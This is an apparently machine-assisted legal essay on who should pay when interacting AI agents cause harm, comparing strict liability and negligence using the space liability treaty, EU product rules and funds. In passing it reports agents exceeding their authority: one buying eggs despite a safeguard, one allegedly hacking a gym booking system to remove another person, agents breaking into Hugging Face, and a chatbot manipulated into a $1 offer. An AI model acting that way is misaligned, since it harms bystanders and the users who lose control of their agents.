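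### Which assumptions fail for agents

The examples so far assume that A knows its carelessness raises the risk to C from 5 to 12 percent. With agents it has never met, A can only guess these risks. Suppose it thinks they are half as large, 2.5 and 6 percent. Under strict liability, it expects care to cost $6.50 and carelessness $6, so it is careless. Under negligence with perfect proof, it would still spend $4 on care to avoid an expected $6 in damages. Franzoni, who studies injurers and victims with different beliefs about risk, recommends strict liability with damages above the actual loss when the injurer thinks the risk is lower than the victim does. Damages of $120 would be enough to make A take care.

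Shavell also assumes that the two sides make their decisions separately. If A and B use the same developer's agent, one company designs both sides. Under his proposal, the developer would pay the State for the harm to each side, and its customers would still bear their own losses. The developer and its customers would together bear twice the cost of the accident and could spend too much on preventing it.

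Finally, one firm's care may be nearly useless unless the other firm takes care too. Suppose B would again suffer the loss, and the risk is 20 percent if neither firm caps its agent, 19 percent if one does, and 5 percent if both do. Using both caps is worthwhile because it reduces the total expected cost from $20 to $13. But under Shavell's proposal, a firm that expects the other to do nothing would face an expected cost of $23 with a cap ($4 plus $19) and $20 without one, so both firms could stay careless indefinitely. Shavell shows that careful behaviour is stable once everyone has adopted it, but he doesn't show that everyone will adopt it.

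A fault rule can do better in this case. Suppose a court expects every firm to have a cap and makes A pay for the whole loss if it doesn't have one. Even if A's fault could be proved only 30 percent of the time, A would expect to pay at least $5.70 without a cap, so it would spend the $4 on one whatever B did. The but-for test could undo this incentive, because if neither firm had a cap, A could argue that its own would almost certainly have made no difference.

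## Strict liability to bystanders and fault between participants

If the space treaty's two rules applied to AI agents, whoever deploys an agent would have to pay bystanders for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless. Participants could recover from one another only by proving fault. Firm C would have to show that the agents of firms A and B jammed the warehouse and stopped C's deliveries, and could then collect its $900,000 loss from either firm. A and B would argue about carelessness only with each other, over how to split that payment and who should bear their own losses of $120,000 and $30,000.

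### Who has proposed something similar

Herbosch and Hertzfeld each support part of this rule. Herbosch finds the case for strict liability stronger when the victim had no choice about relying on an agent, and Hertzfeld would make States absolutely liable to uninvolved third parties in orbit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) covers cross-border harm that AI does to third parties, but not the losses of developers and deployers. It identifies strict liability and shared compensation funds as ideas that AI law could borrow from the law on nuclear power and vaccines.

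Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would make the developer of an AI model liable to people who were not using it. This liability would apply if the model did something that would be a tort for a human and the user neither intended nor could have expected it.

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to its web page *AI liability directive*, which tracks the later proposal. The 2020 text would have protected anyone harmed by a system they did not operate. If ordering agents had counted as high-risk, A could have claimed from B without proving fault, even though A's own agent had helped cause the jam.

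None of these proposals would bar a firm from claiming under strict liability because its own agent took part in the harm. Such a bar is an extrapolation from Article III of the space treaty. The best argument for it is economic. When both firms can take care, strict liability only changes whose carelessness someone has to prove.

### Replacing the line between ground and orbit

The treaty mostly uses location, which is easy to check, to decide which of its two rules applies. AI agents have no such boundary. A, B and C, for example, all used the same warehouse. A court could instead ask whether the victim ran one of the agents, agreed to the risk, or could have reduced it.

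| Victim | Ran one of the agents? | Agreed to the risk? | Could have reduced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm C | No | No | Hardly |
| Firm A, claiming from B | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, with a cap |
| Shopper with a buying agent | Yes | Only to the agent's terms of use | A little |
| Patient whose records leak | No | Perhaps, by accepting a privacy notice | No |
| Shop on a marketplace full of agents | Not necessarily | Yes, by joining | Only by leaving |

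**Participation** is the easiest of the three to prove, because the warehouse's log shows whose agents sent orders. But a claimant should count as a participant only if its agent helped cause the harm, and the defendant should have to prove that it did. Otherwise, C would lose its protection even if its agent had only checked once a day for a free delivery slot, adding one request to the thousands in the jam.

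Firms could also exploit the test. A could move its deliveries into a subsidiary that ran no agents, and the subsidiary could claim A's $120,000 from B as a bystander. To prevent this, a court would have to treat companies under common ownership as one. A more serious problem is that bystanders may become rare. If nine in ten firms that use the warehouse run ordering agents that add to a jam, nine in ten victims have to prove fault, and the rule hardly differs from ordinary negligence.

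**Consent** has more moral appeal but is a poor reason to treat A and C differently. A accepted the risks of its own agent but not those of B's, which it had never heard of. Similarly, an airline passenger accepts the risks of flying but not of being hit by a satellite, and the treaty's absolute rule protects passengers. If A accepted the risk of meeting other agents by sending its own to a busy warehouse, then C arguably accepted that risk too, because C also knew that other firms used the warehouse.

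**Control** comes closest to the reason for treating bystanders differently, which is that they can do little to protect themselves. But a court would have to examine which precautions each victim could have taken. A's lawyers would argue, for example, that C could have booked space in a second warehouse, and strict liability is supposed to spare C this kind of argument.

Participation therefore seems the best starting point, with an exception for private individuals, who would count as bystanders even when their own agents took part. This combination is also an extrapolation, since none of the proposals above contains it. The reason for the exception is that individuals may have little control over their agents. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a Washington Post reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, despite a safeguard OpenAI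 had built to prevent such purchases. If OpenAI could not prevent the purchase, the reporter had little chance of doing so.

### A shopper whose agent is outwitted

Suppose a shopper's agent negotiates with a retailer's agent over a washing machine that usually costs $600. The retailer's agent bargains better, and the shopper pays $780. Treating the shopper as a bystander does not mean the retailer should refund the extra $180. If it did, buyers could always reclaim whatever they paid above the usual price, and no sale between agents would be final.

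Strict liability should probably not cover the terms of a bargain. If the retailer's agent won the negotiation by falsely claiming that only one washing machine was left, the law on misrepresentation and consumer protection already applies. English law can let a buyer cancel a contract over a false statement even if the seller made it innocently. If the machine then flooded the shopper's kitchen, the claim would be for damaged property, and there would be no reason to treat the shopper worse for having used an agent.

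A contract can also leave the shopper with the losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. Those shoppers would have to seek compensation from the retailer rather than the bank.

The exception for individuals would not help a business whose agent makes a bad deal. Haykel recounts how people persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to offer a Chevrolet Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1. If a customer's agent had persuaded the chatbot, the dealer would be a participant and could recover only by showing fault. That seems right, because the dealer chose to let the public use a poorly prepared chatbot.

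### A person whose data leaks

A clinic's agent asks an insurer's agent whether a patient's treatment is covered and includes the diagnosis. The insurer's agent copies the message to the patient's employer, which pays for the policy. The patient ran neither agent and could not have stopped them, so the patient is clearly a bystander. But a rule that copied the treaty's definition of damage would give the patient no compensation, because nobody was physically hurt and no property was damaged.

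European data protection law already protects the patient better. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the patient must show that someone broke the rules and that this caused harm, but need not prove carelessness. A company avoids liability if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. The law firm CMS explains that this exemption is limited, and that courts need not consider how serious the company's fault was when they set compensation.

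If the clinic and the insurer were both responsible for the leak, the patient could collect the whole amount from either, and the one that paid could recover the other's share. This is very close to the rule for bystanders and participants, except that the patient must first show a breach of the Regulation. The patient therefore needs a new strict rule less than C does, at least in Europe.

### A business that depends on a platform full of agents

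Some platforms now exist mainly for agents to deal with each other. Mukherjee and Chang cite a report that one of them, Moltbook, had 1.5 million agents by February 2026. They warn that an agent may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, so that nobody can trace the harm to any one person's choices.

Suppose a candle shop sells through a marketplace of this kind, and buyers' agents learn from each other to place large orders and cancel them at the last minute, which costs the shop $40,000. If the shop runs no agent, it is a bystander, but strict liability helps only if it can name a defendant. Suing one buyer for the full $40,000 would be harsh if that buyer's agent had cancelled two orders out of 10,000. If the shop does run an agent that played a part, it must also prove that people it cannot identify were at fault.

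English law partly addresses harm with many small causes. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, explains that a claimant may succeed by showing that a careless party "materially contributed to the damage", even if its contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule could not apply to AI. But the shop would still have to prove that each buyer it sued had been careless.

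The company that runs the marketplace is another possible defendant. Under the space treaty, a State is liable for a satellite launched from its territory. By analogy, the company could pay the shop and recover the money from the buyers responsible. It knows who they are, can ban mass cancellations, and can charge for the risk. A charge of 60 cents for each of 1.5 million agents would raise $900,000, enough to cover one loss the size of C's. This analogy is again an extrapolation, and a marketplace that must pay for its users' agents has good reason to exclude small or unfamiliar users.

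### Who should pay in the launching State's place

A launching State is liable because of the launch, not because it built the satellite. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is therefore the deployer, who decides to put the agent to work and profits from it. A deployer is also usually easier for the victim to find than the developer of a model several steps up the supply chain.

This works for firms like A and B, but less well for private individuals. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian man who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. That person was a bystander, and the man was the deployer. If the agent had wrecked the system for 200 gyms, a strict rule aimed at deployers could have bankrupted him over a request to book a class.

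The developer could pay instead. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share. A developer can correct every copy of an agent at once and usually has more money than its users. But the developer does not decide how many orders A places, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that A exists.

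Li proposes a wider definition of "launching State" for space objects controlled by AI. It would include States that procure or control the AI and, as a further step, private companies that do so. In the warehouse example, this approach would cover both A and its developer. The treaty already allows several launching States, each liable for the whole loss, so liability would not have to fall on only one.

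Choosing one party to hold liable does have advantages, however. Nuclear liability treaties channel claims to the plant's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims then know whom to sue, and only one company has to insure against the whole risk. If A, its developer and the company that trained the underlying model each had to insure against C's entire loss, they could pay for much of the same cover three times.

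Insurers could also pay victims. *The Agent Economy* compares three arrangements: the person or company behind an agent pays, an insurer pays, or the agent's owner deposits money in advance to cover possible harm. It recommends having the party behind the agent pay at first, then moving towards insurance and deposits as the market matures. A deposit is simple to collect but ties up money, and a $50,000 deposit would cover less than 6 percent of C's loss.

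The most workable choice is probably to make business deployers liable to bystanders and require them to insure, with developers paying when the deployer is a private individual. That still leaves the problem of agents nobody admits to running. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not cover AI agents with no owner, and calls for a kind of credit system for AI. A simpler partial remedy would be for warehouses and marketplaces to refuse agents that cannot show who insures them.

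The comparison with space is weakest on solvency. The treaty makes States pay, and a State can nearly always afford to. A company that runs agents may have almost no assets, or may dissolve before C can sue. A government could guarantee payment, as some do for nuclear accidents that exceed what private insurers will cover. Tran questions whether public money should underwrite private AI that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. A levy on deployers would avoid using public money, but careful firms would then pay for harm caused by careless ones.

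### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the most important existing strict liability law for AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems supplied over the internet. The manufacturer is liable without proof of fault, and so is a company that sells someone else's product under its own name. A contract cannot take away the victim's rights.

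The Directive protects people but not companies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Purely economic loss and breaches of privacy do not count on their own. C's claim would therefore fail, both because C is a company and because it lost only money. The leaked diagnosis would not qualify either, because leaking data does not count as losing it under the Directive.

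The victim must still prove a defect, which means that the product was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. In applying this test, courts must consider how the product may be affected by other products that people can be expected to use alongside it, as well as the product's ability to keep learning. Both factors matter for interacting agents. The European Parliament and Council add in the preamble that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm from a product it designed with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour".

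In a hypothetical case, a family's heating agent and its landlord's energy-saving agent, built by different developers, keep overriding each other until the heating shuts down. A pipe freezes and bursts, ruining €30,000 of the family's furniture. The family sues the developer of the heating agent. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the heating agent was defective.

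If the developer hands over the logs but nobody can make sense of them, the court must still presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that proving them is excessively difficult and the family shows that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. It cannot reduce what it owes the family by blaming the landlord's agent, but it may be able to recover part of the money from that agent's developer.

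The developer's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, not on what this developer knew. Published experiments on agents that obstruct each other therefore make it harder to use every year, even when the two agents involved had never interacted before.

Although the family ran one of the two agents, the Directive protects it. In effect, the law separates private victims from businesses, not bystanders from participants. That supports an exception for individuals but leaves small businesses unprotected. The Directive also targets manufacturers, so A would not be liable merely for running an agent it had bought, unless it had substantially modified the agent. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a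 company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the product rules, it would have covered companies as well as people, and any kind of damage that national law compensates. C could have used it only after proving that A or B was careless.

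The Commission withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025, because it thought agreement among governments was unlikely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. One of the Parliament's committees had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. A 2024 study for the Parliament, by contrast, had recommended a broader law on software that combined fault-based and strict liability.

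The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate includes harm during testing. The new product rules might not cover such harm, because they apply only once a company has put a product on the market or into commercial use.

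### Dangerous activities and employers

Hertzfeld thought that the American rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities could cover orbital debris. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts should apply the same rule to advanced AI, because such systems create a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He cites a report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Such a delay would make it hard to compare the company with a careful driver.

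Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. An American court may therefore soon have to consider what OpenAI owes.

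Even if Porcaro is right about agents that can hack, his argument does not extend easily to agents that order stock. The traditional doctrine covers harm to people, land and belongings, which excludes C's lost revenue. Ordering goods is also rarely dangerous. For that reason, it also fits poorly with one of the usual reasons for the treaty's absolute rule, the high risk of space activities (Redigonda, *Space Liability*).

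Another reason for absolute liability, the injured party's lack of information, applies better to AI agents. Li explains that people on the ground once knew far less about a satellite than the State that launched it, though he thinks this gap has narrowed as information about space has become public. C knows far less than A and B, the firms that run the ordering agents, because they hold nearly all the logs.

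In English law, an employer's liability for its staff does not extend to AI agents, but Mishcon de Reya describes another basis on which some victims could claim. A hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, and an employer owes its staff a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. The Taskforce thinks anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm they had a duty to prevent, even if their decision to use AI was not negligent.

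If a hospital's scheduling agent and a blood bank's delivery agent kept rescheduling around each other and a patient was harmed as a result, the patient might therefore win a claim against the hospital without showing that it had chosen or supervised its agent badly. C could not make such a claim against A or B, because they owed it no special duty of this kind.

### Funds and bills

A fund can pay victims without anyone deciding who was at fault. Haykel calls this the "net", as opposed to the "stick" of lawsuits and the "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose what they do. The American vaccine injury programme is such a fund, financed by a tax on each dose.

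Funds work well for harm that nobody can trace, such as the candle shop's losses. They still need a test for which losses qualify, and "an AI agent was involved" would soon cover much of commerce. If every firm contributes the same amount, funds also weaken the incentive to take care. The marketplace could reduce this problem by charging more for agents with a history of mass cancellations.

The new Directive allows EU countries to use compensation funds when a victim cannot recover damages because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. The funds should preferably not be financed with public money. But they would compensate only individuals harmed by defective products, so they would not help the candle shop if it is a company.

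American bills differ over who should bear the risk. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones. The RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools that professionals use, in exchange for disclosures about how the tools work. The RISE Act is an example of Haykel's carrot. The case for this protection could make sense when a doctor who chose the tool is harmed, but it seems weaker when the harm falls on a patient who had no say in the choice.

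Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. These ideas respond to hacking by powerful models, and a law limited to such attacks would not cover two ordinary agents that overload a warehouse.

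### Unlimited economic loss

The most serious objection to strict liability for C is that economic losses spread. Suppose 30 firms ship through the jammed warehouse and each loses $900,000. Their losses total $27 million, and their customers, their customers' customers and the workers who miss out on overtime lose money too. A and B could owe all of this after an accident in which nobody was careless, and an insurer could hardly set a premium for that risk.

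The treaty and the Directive avoid this problem by excluding purely economic loss. That is the safest solution, but C must then prove negligence to recover anything, even though the strict rule was meant to help victims like C. A compromise would cover only firms that were using the jammed warehouse, up to a total limit. With a limit of $10 million, each of the 30 firms would receive about $333,000, or 37 percent of its loss. The European Parliament's 2020 text similarly limited liability to €1 million for damage to property and for some other harm that led to economic loss.

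A limit makes the risk insurable but weakens the incentive to prevent the largest jams. It would be more sensible to start with strict liability for injury and for harm to property or personal data, then extend it to a limited range of economic losses once insurers have some claims to learn from. C would at first have no strict liability claim for its economic loss, but it could still claim in negligence.

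### Discouraged innovation

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last effect is plausible, since a developer that had to pay for whatever its customers did with an agent might prefer to run the ordering service itself, where it could at least control the risk.

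Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, answered the general complaint by comparing AI to an exploding phone charger. She said nobody calls such a charger innovative and everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Her comparison works for defective agents, but less well when two agents each did what their owners wanted.

A better version of the objection is that strict liability can stop A from running an agent that does more good than harm. Suppose that each time A runs its agent, A gains $8, its customers gain another $5, and bystanders suffer an expected loss of $10. Running the agent is worthwhile because the total benefit of $13 exceeds the expected harm. Under strict liability, A would switch the agent off because it would expect to pay $10 to gain $8. Under negligence, a careful A would run it and leave C and others with the $10 expected loss.

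Strict liability can therefore discourage useful activity, but that does not mean C should pay for A's customers to benefit. A could raise its prices, or the government could subsidize each use by a little over $2. For open-source software, lawmakers can copy the Directive's exemption for non-commercial projects and put the liability on the companies that build products from those projects.

### A model that has hardly been tested

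The claim over Cosmos 954 remains the only formal one made under the treaty, and no tribunal has applied either of the treaty's two rules. *Closing the Liability Loophole* accepts that the Convention makes clear who is legally responsible, but argues that it does not deter harm or compensate for it fairly. The treaty therefore does not show that separate rules for bystanders and participants work in practice.

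Other laws provide better evidence for strict liability. For more than a century, many countries have made employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault, and insurers routinely cover the cost. However, these schemes deal mainly with bodily injury and pay according to fixed scales, so they provide little evidence about losses like C's.

Strict liability could still matter even if AI cases rarely reach a judgment. After the attack on his company, Hugging Face's chief executive said he was not suing OpenAI and asked for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also wanted complete records of what the agents had done.

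A well-known company can make such demands in public, but C can rely only on the strength of its legal claim. If C has an 80 percent chance of proving each point, that claim is worth roughly $200,000 more under strict liability than in negligence. C could therefore hold out for a larger settlement without a court deciding the case.
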